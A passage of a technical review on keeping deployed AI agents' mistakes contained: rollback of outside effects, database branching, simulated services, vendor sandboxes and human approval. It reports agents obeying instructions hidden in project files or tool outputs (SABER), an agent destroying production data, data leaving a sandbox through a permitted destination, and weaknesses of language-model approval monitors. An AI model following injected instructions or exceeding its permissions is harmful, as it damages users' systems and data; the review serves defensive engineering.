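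Marking an action's outcome as unknown avoids the false certainty of a log that lists every action as done or not done, but the outcome still needs resolving. The software can request a receipt from the provider if somebody has written a routine for that provider. Otherwise, it can flag the task for a person. In one part of the evaluation, the software passed the safety check in all 33 tasks, and none of the 119 effects was unauthorised. Those figures are mainly evidence that the software controls permissions, and they don't measure how often a real provider would leave an outcome unknown.

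In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask what the agent should do next. The table applies their options to the new volume.

| Option | Condition |
|---|---|
| Send the request again | The provider recognises it as a repeat by its idempotency key, a unique label that must not have expired |
| Ask whether the volume exists | A "no" settles the matter only if no earlier request can still take effect |
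| Wait | The provider guarantees a time by which the request will have taken effect or failed |
| Compensate by deleting the volume | Nothing depends on the volume yet, and this request may time out as well |
| Hand over to a person | None, but the task remains unfinished until the person acts |

Their controller keeps a set *B* of all the states the outside service could be in, given what the agent has seen. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the new set is

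*B′* = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* ∈ *B*, obs(*s*, *a*) = *o* },

where *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows from *s*, and obs(*s*, *a*) is what the agent would then observe. In other words, the controller works out the consequences of the action for every possible state and discards those that don't match the reply.

Here, *B* starts with three possibilities: the provider never received the request, has created the volume, or is still creating it. If the agent lists the volumes and the new one is missing, the controller can rule out the second possibility, provided the list is up to date. Resending the request would be right if the first one was lost, but would produce two volumes if it was still in progress. The controller refuses any action that would cause a new violation in any remaining state, however improbable. It declares the task complete only if the goal holds in all remaining states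 and no pending request can undo that.

In an experiment with 37 simulated situations, a planner that looked several steps ahead safely completed 28, as did each of three simpler methods, including one that mostly asks and waits. Stopping immediately completed only two. Compared with one set of simple rules, the planner saved four of 192 invented fee units but took 9.5 seconds to compute its decisions instead of 0.14. An operator probably doesn't need an elaborate planner, as long as something checks every action against all the possible states.

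None of the methods solved the remaining nine situations. In three, the provider offered no way to ask about the outcome. In two, the effect could arrive after the deadline, and in another two, a duplicate might already have been on its way when recovery began. In the last two, either the provider didn't check permissions when the effect took place or the agent's budget was too small. Most of these obstacles came from the service or from earlier events, not from the agent's choice of action.

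A second experiment tested two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 58 pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, the model saw only the evidence about the service. In the other, it also saw the planner's recommendation. The same safety check screened the model's proposals in both. The models safely completed 30 runs with the recommendation and 9 without it. The researchers had chosen the test and its main measure beforehand, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0078). But they had used the same task families during development, and the entire gain came from eight of the 19 families.

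Without advice, the models made 399 proposals, and the safety check rejected 317 as unsafe. With advice, it still rejected 123 of 272. Larger models would probably do better, but these results are a reason not to let a model decide alone whether to resend a payment.

Zhu and colleagues also gave the controller a complete list of the ways each request could turn out, including possible delays and the results of later attempts. Such a list is rarely available in production. If a real provider behaves in a way that isn't on the list, the controller may rule out the true state and approve a harmful retry. It stops when a reply contradicts every state it considered possible, but an unforeseen outcome might not produce such a reply.

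### From test services to production

Yan, Dong and colleagues, Perera and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues report no experiments that reversed a change in a live cloud account, payment system or mail service. Yan's sandbox reversed only changes to local files, although installing a package may involve a download from a real server. Dong and colleagues used recorded coding tasks. The bookings in Perera and colleagues' experiments existed only in a simulation or in tools they had written. Zhu and colleagues used synthetic requests and simulated the passage of time. Cordon ran inside a commercial agent product, but its reported rollback tests cover local workspaces, and its main security test counts harmful effects that it stopped before release.

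For local files and processes, the measured speeds should carry over to real projects of similar size, because a directory in a test sandbox behaves much like one in a sandbox used for real work. These results give little support for giving up rollback in private workspaces because of the delay, even if a company's own tools prove ten times slower than DeltaBox.

The results on outside effects carry over much less well. In a simulation, someone has written a cancellation tool for the test and given it permission to act. A live service may charge a cancellation fee, reject the agent's key, or have sold the seat to someone else before the agent tries to book it again. The final state can also look right even though an action was duplicated. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds one charge, the balance is correct, but the customer has received two bank notifications. Zhu and colleagues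 therefore checked the full history of effects as well as the final state.

A company using these methods on production systems has to supply what the simulations assumed. For each tool that changes something, its developers should declare the compensating tool and its inputs, and the harness should treat a missing declaration as a sign that the action is irreversible. Such actions are good candidates for delayed release or human approval. Requests that create something or move money should carry an idempotency key if the provider accepts one, and the developers need to know how long the key remains valid. If a request times out and there is neither a key nor a reliable way to query the outcome, a person may have to check the provider's records.

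Zhu and colleagues outline a more realistic experiment. Researchers would use a provider's test account with invented customers, deliberately drop some of the provider's replies, and compare the agent's recovery with the guarantees in the provider's documentation. The test account would run the provider's own software without moving real money. The experiment would still leave out the customers and colleagues who act on a change before anyone reverses it.

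## Tests on copies: staging environments, database branches and simulated services

A company can keep an agent's mistakes away from real customers by giving its tools a provider's test account, a copy of the company's own systems, a simulation of an outside service, or a preview that shows what a change would do without making it. In each case, an approved change still has to be applied to production.

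### Four substitutes for production

| Substitute | What it copies | Time and storage | How an approved change reaches production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staging environment | Servers, programs and settings, often with less data | Long set-up and permanent running costs | Someone repeats the change there |
| Copy-on-write database branch | A database or table as it was at one moment | Little at first, then more with every change | A merge, or the same commands run again |
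| Simulated service | The service's responses to requests | Programming work or a model call per request, and little storage | The harness sends the request to the real service |
| Preview | Nothing | Usually seconds, and almost no storage | The tool applies the saved plan or sends the request for real |

A staging environment needs its own credentials, because a key that also works on production removes the separation between the two. In the PocketOS incident, an agent working on staging destroyed production data.

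A copy-on-write branch starts with the same data as its parent and stores only what changes afterwards. A simulated service is a program or language model that answers in place of an outside service such as a payment company.

Some tools that manage live systems can preview a change before making it. Terraform, a program that sets up cloud resources from configuration files, reads the current state of each resource from the provider, compares it with the files, and lists what it would create, change or destroy. It can't list values that don't exist yet, such as a new server's address. Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, offers a server-side dry run, in which the live server checks permissions, fills in default settings and validates the request, but doesn't save the result. The dry run can't show whether a program would crash on launch, because no container starts.

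### How a branch avoids copying the data

*Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes branching in MatrixOne, a database that stores tables in files it never modifies. MatrixOne creates a branch by copying only the list of files. Branching a 100 GB table took 0.20 seconds and 314 KB of storage, compared with 114.6 seconds and 34 GB for a full copy.

Production usually keeps changing while the agent works on its branch. Replacing production with the branch would erase those changes, so MatrixOne compares three versions of each row: the one at the time of branching, the branch's and production's. If only one side has changed a row, MatrixOne keeps that change. If both have changed it differently, MatrixOne follows a rule set in advance to stop the merge, keep production's row or take the branch's.

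Merging 1,000 changed rows took 0.35 seconds, and merging a million took 16.1 seconds. Most of the team that reported these results works for MatrixOne's developer, but the method explains why merge time depends more on the number of changes than on the size of the table.

Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, add branches to existing databases without modifying them. Their software, Chronos, gives each branch a range of whole numbers and a reading point *f* within it. Each version of a record also has a range, and a branch sees the version for which

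low ≤ *f* < high,

unless that version is marked as deleted. Suppose a record has the range 0 to 100, a new branch reads at 11, and production reads at 20. Both see the same record. If the agent changes it in the branch, Chronos stores the new version for 11 to 20 and keeps the old one for 0 to 11 and 20 to 100. The branch then sees the new value and production the old one.

The database checks only one extra condition per record, however many branches exist. But every query to these tables has to go through Chronos, including those from ordinary production programs. In tests with PostgreSQL, throughput was 1.18 to 1.75 times lower than without Chronos.

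### Performance with many branches

An agent that compares many possible solutions may need hundreds of branches for one task. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of branching a database on five such workloads, and none completed all five within the limit of two hours each.

The two most capable products failed for different reasons. Neon starts a separate database server for each branch, which keeps queries fast, but its hosted service allowed only 20 active branches. It completed 33 steps of a search that needed 1,000. Dolt stores all branches in one tree of data blocks, so a new branch is little more than a pointer. It completed 170 steps, but reads slowed as branches and changes accumulated.

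Neon took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. Some of Dolt's reads, however, took up to 4,000 times as long as Neon's. The first two ratios somewhat overstate the effect of the databases' designs, because Neon's times include network requests to a hosted service, while Dolt ran on the researchers' own server.

The amount of extra storage depended on what the agent changed. On the software development workload, which alters the structure of tables, Neon used about 4 GB and Dolt used 93 MB. Ang and colleagues warn that Neon's figures are rough because Neon updates them hourly and the two systems completed different numbers of steps.

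Prototypes from September 2026 do much better. Zhou and colleagues report that Chronos completed all five workloads and that Neon took 53 times as long as Chronos to create a branch. Gou and colleagues ran 1,000 agents at once, each with its own branch, in 400 seconds. Both results come from the systems' developers, but they suggest that the failures in the spring were due to the limits of particular products.

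Branch creation time hardly matters for an operations agent that needs one branch per task. Zhou and colleagues replayed 11 office and coding workflows and added the time the model had originally taken. The model accounted for an average of 91% of the total time with Chronos, but 53% with a separate branching tool for each kind of storage, so poorly combined tools can still cause a noticeable delay.

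### Keeping files and databases consistent

Branching only the database may not be enough. The programs that use it have to branch with it, just as DeltaBox restores files and running programs to the same moment. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Python session that still has the tables of an abandoned branch in memory.

Merging has the same difficulty. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, agents investigated simulated incidents. Each wrote a report to a file system, its details to a database and an entry to a search index, then merged all three into a shared branch. When 32 agents did these merges separately, only 10 finished without ever letting others see a report that lacked one of its records.

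Chronos stores all the changes invisibly, then publishes them by updating a single central record. All 32 agents finished without a violation in 378 seconds, compared with 6,876 seconds when they ran one at a time. Chronos coordinates only the storage it manages, so a merge can't include an email or a payment.

### Programs and models that imitate a service

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presented ToolEmu, an early attempt to test agents without any real tools. A language model read the description of a tool and made up its response, and another model judged whether the agent had done something harmful. Researchers could therefore test how an agent handled bank transfers without building a simulated banking system. Human raters judged that roughly two-thirds of the failures ToolEmu found would also be failures in reality.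 That makes it useful for finding risks, but the figure doesn't measure how many real failures it missed.

Later systems still invent their results. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) instructs the model to return realistic results "with concrete, specific data". If the operations agent asked such a simulator for a list of volumes, it would get plausible volumes that don't exist.

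The harder problem is keeping track of what the agent has changed. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the full state of a simulated service, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the response and the new state. The models got the state right in 97–100% of cases when the call changed nothing, but did much worse when it changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 got the state right in 22% of calls with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six, and 4% with seven to twelve.

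The simulator's response to the agent was correct in 80% of the calls with one or two changes. The agent would often receive the right confirmation while the simulator recorded the wrong result, and the mistake would surface only in a later query, if at all. The test was strict, since one wrong value counted as a failure and some values depended on the clock. The models also answered without extended reasoning. Even so, these results are a good reason to have ordinary program code keep the state.

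In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) simulate workplace messaging and calendar applications such as Lark and Slack. They made valid calls to the real services through test accounts and recorded the responses, then provoked errors with missing fields, wrong data types and contradictory values. A language model used these records to write a Python program that imitates each tool and stores its changes. Wang and colleagues report high accuracy, but such a program can reliably reproduce only behaviour that appeared in the recordings. For example, it will lack a limit that the real service applies after 10,000 messages if nobody sent that many during recording.

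A simulation can therefore run a task from start to finish and still give misleading results. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a question of fidelity, separate from whether the task can run.

### What agents did in SABER's containers

*SABER* runs its files, programs and databases in a real container, so their responses are not invented. It tests 13 models on 716 tasks that cover three sources of danger.

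| Source of danger | Tasks | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions hidden in project files or tool outputs | 289 | 70.1% |
| An ordinary request with both safe and unsafe solutions | 186 | 68.3% |
| Warnings in the project that make the request unsafe | 241 | 82.5% |

A run counts as harmful if the agent takes or recommends a forbidden action, or if the recorded changes violate a general rule, such as one against destroying files. Fixed rules detect most of these cases, and a language model checks for harm that develops over several steps. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall rate of harmful runs, 54.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, 84.7%. The rates leave out harmless runs in which the model failed the task or refused it needlessly.

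Every task contains a trap, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cause harm in everyday work. Newer models may do better. The harness made little difference to the average rate on a sample of 100 tasks, which was 70.5% with the original harness and about 68% with two others.

The third group of tasks matters most for tests on copies. Resetting a database can be routine in development but disastrous in production, and often only a settings file or a comment shows which system the agent is using. The models did worst at heeding such signs, so separate credentials are a better safeguard than relying on an agent to notice that it has moved from a copy to the real system.

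The containers in *SABER* use simulated network services and don't reproduce cloud permissions, multiple users with different rights, or long-running services.

### A preview that goes out of date

Suppose a table lists two backups of the customer database, Monday's and Tuesday's, and a nightly program deletes any backup marked as expired. The company requires at least one usable backup at all times.

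| Time | Event | Backups to keep in production |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent marks Monday's backup as expired in its branch, and the check passes because Tuesday's remains | Monday's and Tuesday's |
| 10:20 | An engineer finds that Tuesday's backup is damaged and marks it as expired in production | Monday's |
| 10:30 | A reviewer approves the agent's change, and the database merges it | None |

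The preview was correct at 10:00. Even under the strictest merge rule, the merge reports no conflict because the agent and the engineer changed different rows. That night, the program deletes both backups. Changes to separate rows can together break a rule that neither change breaks alone, which Gou and colleagues list as an open problem.

Repeating the check would help, though comparing the rows again wouldn't. The database can merge the change, test the rule on the result and cancel the merge if the test fails, all in one transaction that blocks other changes to the table. But the company first has to write the rule in a form the database can test.

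Infrastructure previews are partly protected against changes made before they are applied. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its own record of the resources has changed since the plan was made, but this check misses changes made directly on the provider's website. A Kubernetes request can include the version number of the object it was based on, and the server rejects the request if that object has changed. This check covers only that object, so it would also miss the mistake with the two backups if they were separate objects.

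The risk grows with the wait for approval. If relevant changes arrive at random at an average rate *λ*, the probability of at least one during a delay *d* is

1 − e^(−*λd*).

If a relevant change happens every two hours on average, a preview has a 22% chance of being out of date after half an hour, but only a 0.14% chance after ten seconds. A careful human review can catch other mistakes, but the time it takes increases the risk of acting on an outdated preview unless the check runs again after the review.

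### Differences that a copy hides

Even a change that nobody interferes with can behave differently in production than on the agent's own branch, where the agent may be the only user. Ang and colleagues deliberately left other users out of their benchmark, and Neon gives each branch a separate server. A one-minute query that disturbs nobody on the branch competes with customers' orders in production. A change to a table may also have to wait for other programs to finish using the table, and block new ones while it waits.

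Staging environments with little data also don't show how long an update will take in production or how much disk space it will need. An update that rewrites 10,000 rows finishes almost at once, but the same update on a billion rows can run for hours or fill the disk. In the tests by Gou and colleagues, a workload that rewrote entire tables took 13.5 times as long with ten times the data. A branch of the production database is a better place to test such updates because it has the same amount of data as production.

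The branch contains real customers' records, so an agent that reads it can leak them just as it could from production. If the agent tests a reminder program on the branch and the program can still reach the company's mail service, the test messages go to the customers' real addresses. The sandbox's network rules have to block such services or redirect the program's requests to a substitute.

### Payments, messages and outside partners

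A company can make the most usable copies of databases, configuration files and its own programs, because it controls both the software and the data. For other production tools, the quality of the copy depends on the outside service.

Many payment companies offer a test mode with invented card numbers that trigger a successful payment or a particular error. An agent can practise a charge and a refund there, and the developers can check that a repeated request doesn't charge twice. No bank takes part, so the test can't show whether a real customer's bank will decline the card or whether the customer will dispute the charge a month later. A successful test is also weak evidence that the agent has picked the right customer and amount, unless the test data match production.

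The harness can send all messages to a test inbox, where a reviewer can inspect the recipient, text and attachments before release. This tests the content nearly completely. But if the task depends on a reply, a person or a program has to play the recipient, and the real recipient may answer differently or forward the message.

Outside partners are the hardest case. If an agent books freight with a carrier that offers no test system, the company can imitate the carrier from recordings of earlier bookings, but it can't reproduce the space left on tomorrow's lorry or the decisions of the clerk who handles exceptions. Ang and colleagues suggest that outside services provide versioned interfaces, with replay or simulation as the fallback. Unless the carrier adds such an interface or accepts provisional bookings, the agent can rehearse the format of its request but can't fully test a booking without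 making it.

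## Deployed agents: product engineering reports and a practitioner survey

Companies with deployed agents have had to decide which parts of an agent to sandbox, which tools to leave outside the sandbox, and when to ask a person, without waiting for every outside service to offer a test system. A few have publicly explained their decisions, and a survey gives some idea of what the others do.

### Three boundaries at one company

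In its engineering report of May 2026, Anthropic describes a different boundary for each of its three agent products.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Main restriction | What a mistake can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's chat product | A gVisor container on Anthropic's servers | New, temporary files for each session | The container |
| Claude Code | The user's machine, in an operating-system sandbox | Writing only in the project's workspace, no network by default | The workspace |
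| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Access only to folders the user has selected | The selected folders |

The last column leaves out connected services. If a user gives Cowork access to a company's mail or database, the possible damage extends to those systems.

The chat product's container mainly protects Anthropic's servers and protects customers from one another. It is the safest of the three designs for the user but the most limited, because the agent has no lasting workspace.

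Claude Code started without a sandbox. It could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic reasoned that its users were mostly developers, who could judge such requests. Within weeks, it noticed that users were paying less attention to the prompts. It then added a sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, so that commands could run without a prompt as long as they stayed within the sandbox's rules. Anthropic reports that this reduced permission prompts by 84%.

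Cowork is for office workers, many of whom can't tell whether a shell command is dangerous. Anthropic therefore chose a boundary that doesn't depend on the user's judgement. Users can share a folder as read-only, with full write access, or with write access but no permission to delete. The no-delete setting is sensible for important documents, but an agent can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them.

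### What Anthropic moved out of the virtual machine

Cowork's first version ran the whole agent loop inside the virtual machine. This had a security advantage because no program outside could grant an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command. A malicious instruction or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command without them.

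But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. It considers the loss of security minimal, since the file and network rules still apply to all the code the agent runs. This is plausible, but security now depends on the host program never running model-written code itself.

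Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine and onto the host, because some had to reach local databases, they were harder to audit in the virtual machine, and updates to it could break the software they relied on. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

This supports the feasibility objection, at least for this kind of tool, because the company has to rely on the tool's code and credential and any approval it requires. A local server at least lets the company inspect the code and pin the version. The operator of a remote server can change its behaviour after the company approves it, so Anthropic recommends trying unfamiliar remote tools on made-up data first.

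Network rules were less precise than Anthropic had assumed. An outside report showed that data could leave Cowork through a permitted destination even though the sandbox enforced its rules correctly. Anthropic concluded that allowing a destination allows every function that anyone can reach there, and it narrowed the rule so that only requests with the session's own credential get through. A rule that lets the operations agent reach the cloud provider has the same weakness, because it permits both listing and deleting volumes.

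The network filter that Anthropic wrote itself failed, while gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software were dependable. A company that builds its own sandbox should probably spend most of its review time on the parts it adds to established components.

Isolation also limited security monitoring. Many companies install software on employees' computers to detect attacks, and that software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring. A security team may therefore object to a strong sandbox even if it adds little latency.

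### Why OpenHands made containers optional

OpenHands is an open-source coding agent whose first version ran every tool call in a Docker container. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains why the developers dropped this requirement.

The agent and its sandbox ran as separate processes, and a crash in one while the other kept running corrupted the session. When several users shared the service, one agent that opened many web pages could exhaust the container's resources and crash other users' agents. The sandbox requirement also hindered users who wanted tools to run directly on their own machines, so the developers had to write second versions of the tools and MCP support that bypassed the container. The requirement fitted badly with MCP, which, according to Wang and colleagues, assumes that an agent can use local files, credentials and code editors.

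The second version of OpenHands no longer requires containers. The agent and its tools run in one process by default, and an operator who wants isolation can put that whole process in a container with almost no change to the agent's code. The OpenHands developers recommend one container per agent when many customers share a service.

Both versions served users in parallel for 15 days. The table shows failures per 1,000 conversations, excluding those caused by language model providers.

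| Type of failure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Failed authentication between agent and sandbox | 43.0 | 0 |
| Sandbox not ready in time | 18.8 | 0 |
| Lost connections and timeouts | 3.1 | 0 |
| All failures of the system itself | 78.0 | 30.0 |

The total fell by 61%. Most of the remaining failures came from a single software bug, which the developers have since fixed.

The failures that disappeared came from the connection between two separate parts, so these figures aren't a case against sandboxes. Putting both parts in the same container removes the connection and keeps the isolation. The comparison also counts failures, not delays, and the second version differed from the first in many other ways. Wang and colleagues don't report assigning users to the two versions at random.

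Anthropic separated the agent loop from the sandbox because the sandbox sometimes failed to start, while OpenHands brought them together because the link between them kept failing. Neither arrangement is more reliable in general, so an operator has to find out which part of its own system fails most often.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* reports that OpenAI separates the harness from the sandbox to keep credentials away from model-written code. A run can also continue in a new container if the old one is lost. OpenHands instead passes a secret key to a command only when the command needs it, and masks the key in any output. This keeps the key out of the conversation, but a harmful command can still use the key while running.

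### Which vendors supply a sandbox

*Beyond Training*, in its September 2026 comparison, listed OpenAI as the only one of four large vendors with its own sandbox service. According to current documentation, at least two of the other three also have one.

According to Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup*, each session in its Managed Agents service gets a fresh Linux container. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs each session of its sandbox for agent-written code in its own small virtual machine, with separate processor capacity, memory and files, according to *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*. *Beyond Training* itself lists a limit of 1,000 code executions per minute for Google, which suggests that Google also runs sandboxes.

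The comparison probably went wrong because it covered only particular products. For Anthropic, these were the tools for operating a desktop, running shell commands and editing text, and customers do have to provide the environment for those. Whether a vendor "supplies a sandbox" depends on which of its services a company uses.

OpenAI's products differ in a similar way. *Sandbox Agents* covers a toolkit in which the customer's application runs the harness. In a separate hosted service, OpenAI runs the harness, and the customer can choose a sandbox run by OpenAI, one on the customer's infrastructure, or none. Without a sandbox, the agent has no shell or workspace, but it can still call remote MCP servers and functions in the customer's code. It can therefore delete a production volume if one of those tools allows that.

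Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* likewise describes where code runs and how the agent reaches private MCP servers as independent settings. A company can run all of its agent's scripts in a container hosted by Anthropic and still connect the agent to an MCP server in front of its own database, through an encrypted tunnel or a similar private route.

A company can also run the sandbox itself. The agent loop stays at Anthropic, which places each session in a queue. A program on the company's infrastructure collects the session and runs the tool calls. The results still go to Anthropic, because the model uses them to choose its next step. If the program is not running, the session waits, so the company becomes responsible for a delay that has little to do with isolation.

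In Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, customers praise the control over files and software that they get from running the sandbox in their own network, and one cites the security boundary that its own clients require. Anthropic chose these statements for an announcement, so they are evidence of why some customers want the feature, but not of how well it works. This setup may also bring the agent's scripts closer to production systems than a container at Anthropic would. The company then needs strict network rules around the sandbox, and Anthropic warns against keeping the main access key on the same machine, where a tool call could read it.

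### Small sandboxes inside a tool server

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, Brown University, 2026) presents a way to put small sandboxes around individual operations inside a tool server. This is a compromise between running the whole server in a container, which applies the same rules to every call, and running it without one, which lets the server do whatever its code and credentials allow.

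Their main concern is that agents choose tools by written descriptions, which can be wrong. In their example, a tool claims to write text to a file, but it also reports each use, including the length of the text, to an outside server. Their method works as follows:

1. An analysis program examines the tool's code without running it and lists every kind of effect the code could have, such as writing a file or sending data over the network.
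2. The tool's developer wraps each of these operations in a small sandbox. Before the operation runs, the sandbox compares the actual file path or network destination with a policy that arrives with the call.
3. The analysis program checks that no operation bypasses its sandbox and that the tool's code cannot alter the policy.
4. When the model requests the tool, software on the user's side compares the list of effects with the policy for that call. It either refuses the call or sends it to the server together with the policy.

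Code analysis alone would be too strict. It can establish that a tool writes files but not which path the model will supply, so it would have to reject the tool if any path were forbidden. The small sandbox has access to the actual path. But the sandbox alone would depend on the developer putting it everywhere it belongs, and the analysis can check that.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype in three situations, in which an agent saved settings and a key to files, edited proprietary code with a tool that secretly reported its use, or published a project on GitHub. Each situation had an intended version and one with an unwanted effect, such as publishing a secret key along with the project. They recorded two small Claude models in these situations and replayed the sessions under four kinds of protection.

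| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the GitHub case, fixed rules must either allow the connection, which also lets the key out, or block it, which prevents publishing. With a policy for each call, the software can allow the connection if the project contains no secrets. If a file does contain one, the software can hide that file and publish the rest.

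The experiment used only six test cases, all designed by the researchers, which is just enough to demonstrate the idea. The researchers also assumed that every call had a correct policy, and writing those policies may be the hardest part. Developers have to modify their tools, and proving to the user that the server runs the analysed code requires special hardware. The prototype handles tools written in Rust. Many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, which are harder to analyse, so the method would probably reject more harmless calls on those servers.

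Adam and colleagues criticise containers and virtual machines for their overhead but report no timings for their own method. A check before opening a file is presumably quick, but shell commands take more work because the prototype sets up a temporary layer of files and sends network traffic through a filter.

For tools that change production systems, the method has the same limit as an ordinary network rule. The analysis cannot follow a request into a database or a web service, and the sandbox distinguishes network destinations only by domain name. The analysis would show that the operations agent's deletion tool contacts the cloud provider, but not which volume the request will delete. A developer could write an additional check for the volume's identifier. Such a check would help with local MCP servers like the ones Anthropic moved onto the host, because it could limit each operation while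 the server kept its access to the database.

### What practitioners say they do

The best survey evidence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners. Their main results cover 86 systems that were in production or in a pilot with real users.

Of the 53 respondents who answered the question about speed, 66% said their system could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had set no limit. According to the interviews, slow responses were acceptable partly because 15 of the 20 agents could work in the background, for instance by preparing insurance approvals. Some handled their requests hourly or overnight. Teams also compared the agent with a person doing the same task, and an agent that took five minutes was still more than ten times faster.

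In the same survey, 68% of 60 respondents said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. If a two-minute response involves ten steps, each a single tool call, a sandbox that starts in one second and adds 40 milliseconds per call would take up 1.4 seconds, or about 1% of the response time. Starting a new sandbox for every call, at two seconds each, would take up 20 seconds, or 17%. Most of these teams could accept even the slower design, but they would have little reason to choose it.

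Five of the 20 interviewed teams needed real-time responses. Two of them were building voice agents and described latency as a constant engineering problem. In the survey, 14.8% called latency a critical obstacle to deployment and 59.3% a marginal one, but fewer than 30 people answered that question. One interviewed team saved time by storing typical requests with the tool calls they had led to, and reusing those calls for similar requests. This removes the wait for the model, which a faster sandbox cannot shorten. Reusing calls would be dangerous for deletions, because two similar requests may concern different volumes.

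Eleven interviewed teams described how they limited what their agents could do to live systems:

- Six gave their agents read-only access. In one case, the agent investigates faults in running services, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and an engineer carries it out.
- Three used sandboxes or simulated environments. One agent that updates old code makes and tests its changes in a copy of the system, and the changes reach the real code only after automatic checks have passed.
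- One built wrapper interfaces, a layer of simplified functions around its production tools. The agent can call only these functions and doesn't see the details of the systems behind them.
- One gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

Twice as many teams removed write access as used a sandbox to test changes, so the most common answer to the feasibility objection in this group was to avoid the problem by leaving the change to a person. The wrapper is more relevant to companies that want the agent to act. For the operations agent, the wrapper might accept the name of a temporary volume, check that a backup exists, and only then call the provider. Like a scoped credential, it restricts the action itself, but it can also test conditions that a credential usually can't express.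 It only works if the sandbox or the network blocks every other route to the provider.

These answers are already old for such a fast-changing practice. In a May 2026 article, Anthropic reports that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. As an AI developer, Anthropic is hardly a typical company, but its experience suggests that the share of read-only agents may have fallen since 2025.

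The sample has other weaknesses. Pan and colleagues recruited participants largely through their professional networks and at AI agent events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the work and advise against reading them as fixed rates for the whole industry. Even if the sample were random, a 66% result from 53 answers would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

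A survey of deployed agents could also miss projects that failed because they were too slow. This seems less serious here, because the answers about latency looked similar when Pan and colleagues included prototypes and retired systems. They asked how long a response may take but not how much of that time a sandbox uses, which is a larger gap for the objection about time.

People's descriptions of their own systems are weak evidence of how safe those systems are. A team may sincerely describe its agent as read-only when the agent's key also permits deletion, and the team won't find out until the agent tries to delete something. Respondents also don't know about harmful actions that nobody has noticed. Pan and colleagues are planning to audit deployed systems directly. Such an audit could compare the permissions a team reports with those its credentials grant, and measure the same tasks with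 and without the sandbox.

### Approval by a person

Many teams rely on people for judgement that a sandbox can't supply, but human approval causes much more delay than sandboxing. If a coding agent runs 50 commands and a person takes ten seconds to approve each one, approval adds more than eight minutes to the task. If a sandbox removes 84% of the prompts, as Anthropic reports for Claude Code, the remaining eight take 80 seconds. The sandbox adds half a second, at 10 milliseconds per command. On these assumptions, sandboxing makes the task about seven minutes faster.

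Sandboxing would eliminate far fewer permission prompts for an agent that mostly changes production systems. Claude Code doesn't need to prompt when a command stays inside the workspace, but deleting a cloud volume always has an effect outside it. Anthropic doesn't say which tasks its reported 84% reduction in prompts covers.

Users' attention is harder to measure than delay. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. The 93% alone doesn't prove carelessness, because careful users would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were harmless. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be a better measure, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

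It does report comparable figures for an automatic alternative, in which a language model decides which commands need approval. This check misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If ten of 1,000 commands were such actions, the check would let about two of them through and block about four harmless commands. It may well do better than a tired person, but two missed actions are too many if either could delete customer data. Anthropic recommends the check as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

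Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Supervising by interruption suits changes that can be undone. An engineer watching the operations agent can stop it halfway through a long script, but probably can't stop a volume deletion once the agent has requested it.

To reserve people's attention for risky actions, OpenHands uses a language model to rate each tool call as low, medium, high or unknown risk. By default, the agent pauses for approval only when the rating is high. This reduces the number of prompts, but a high-risk call with the wrong rating runs without anyone reviewing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings can be inconsistent and that malicious text can influence them.

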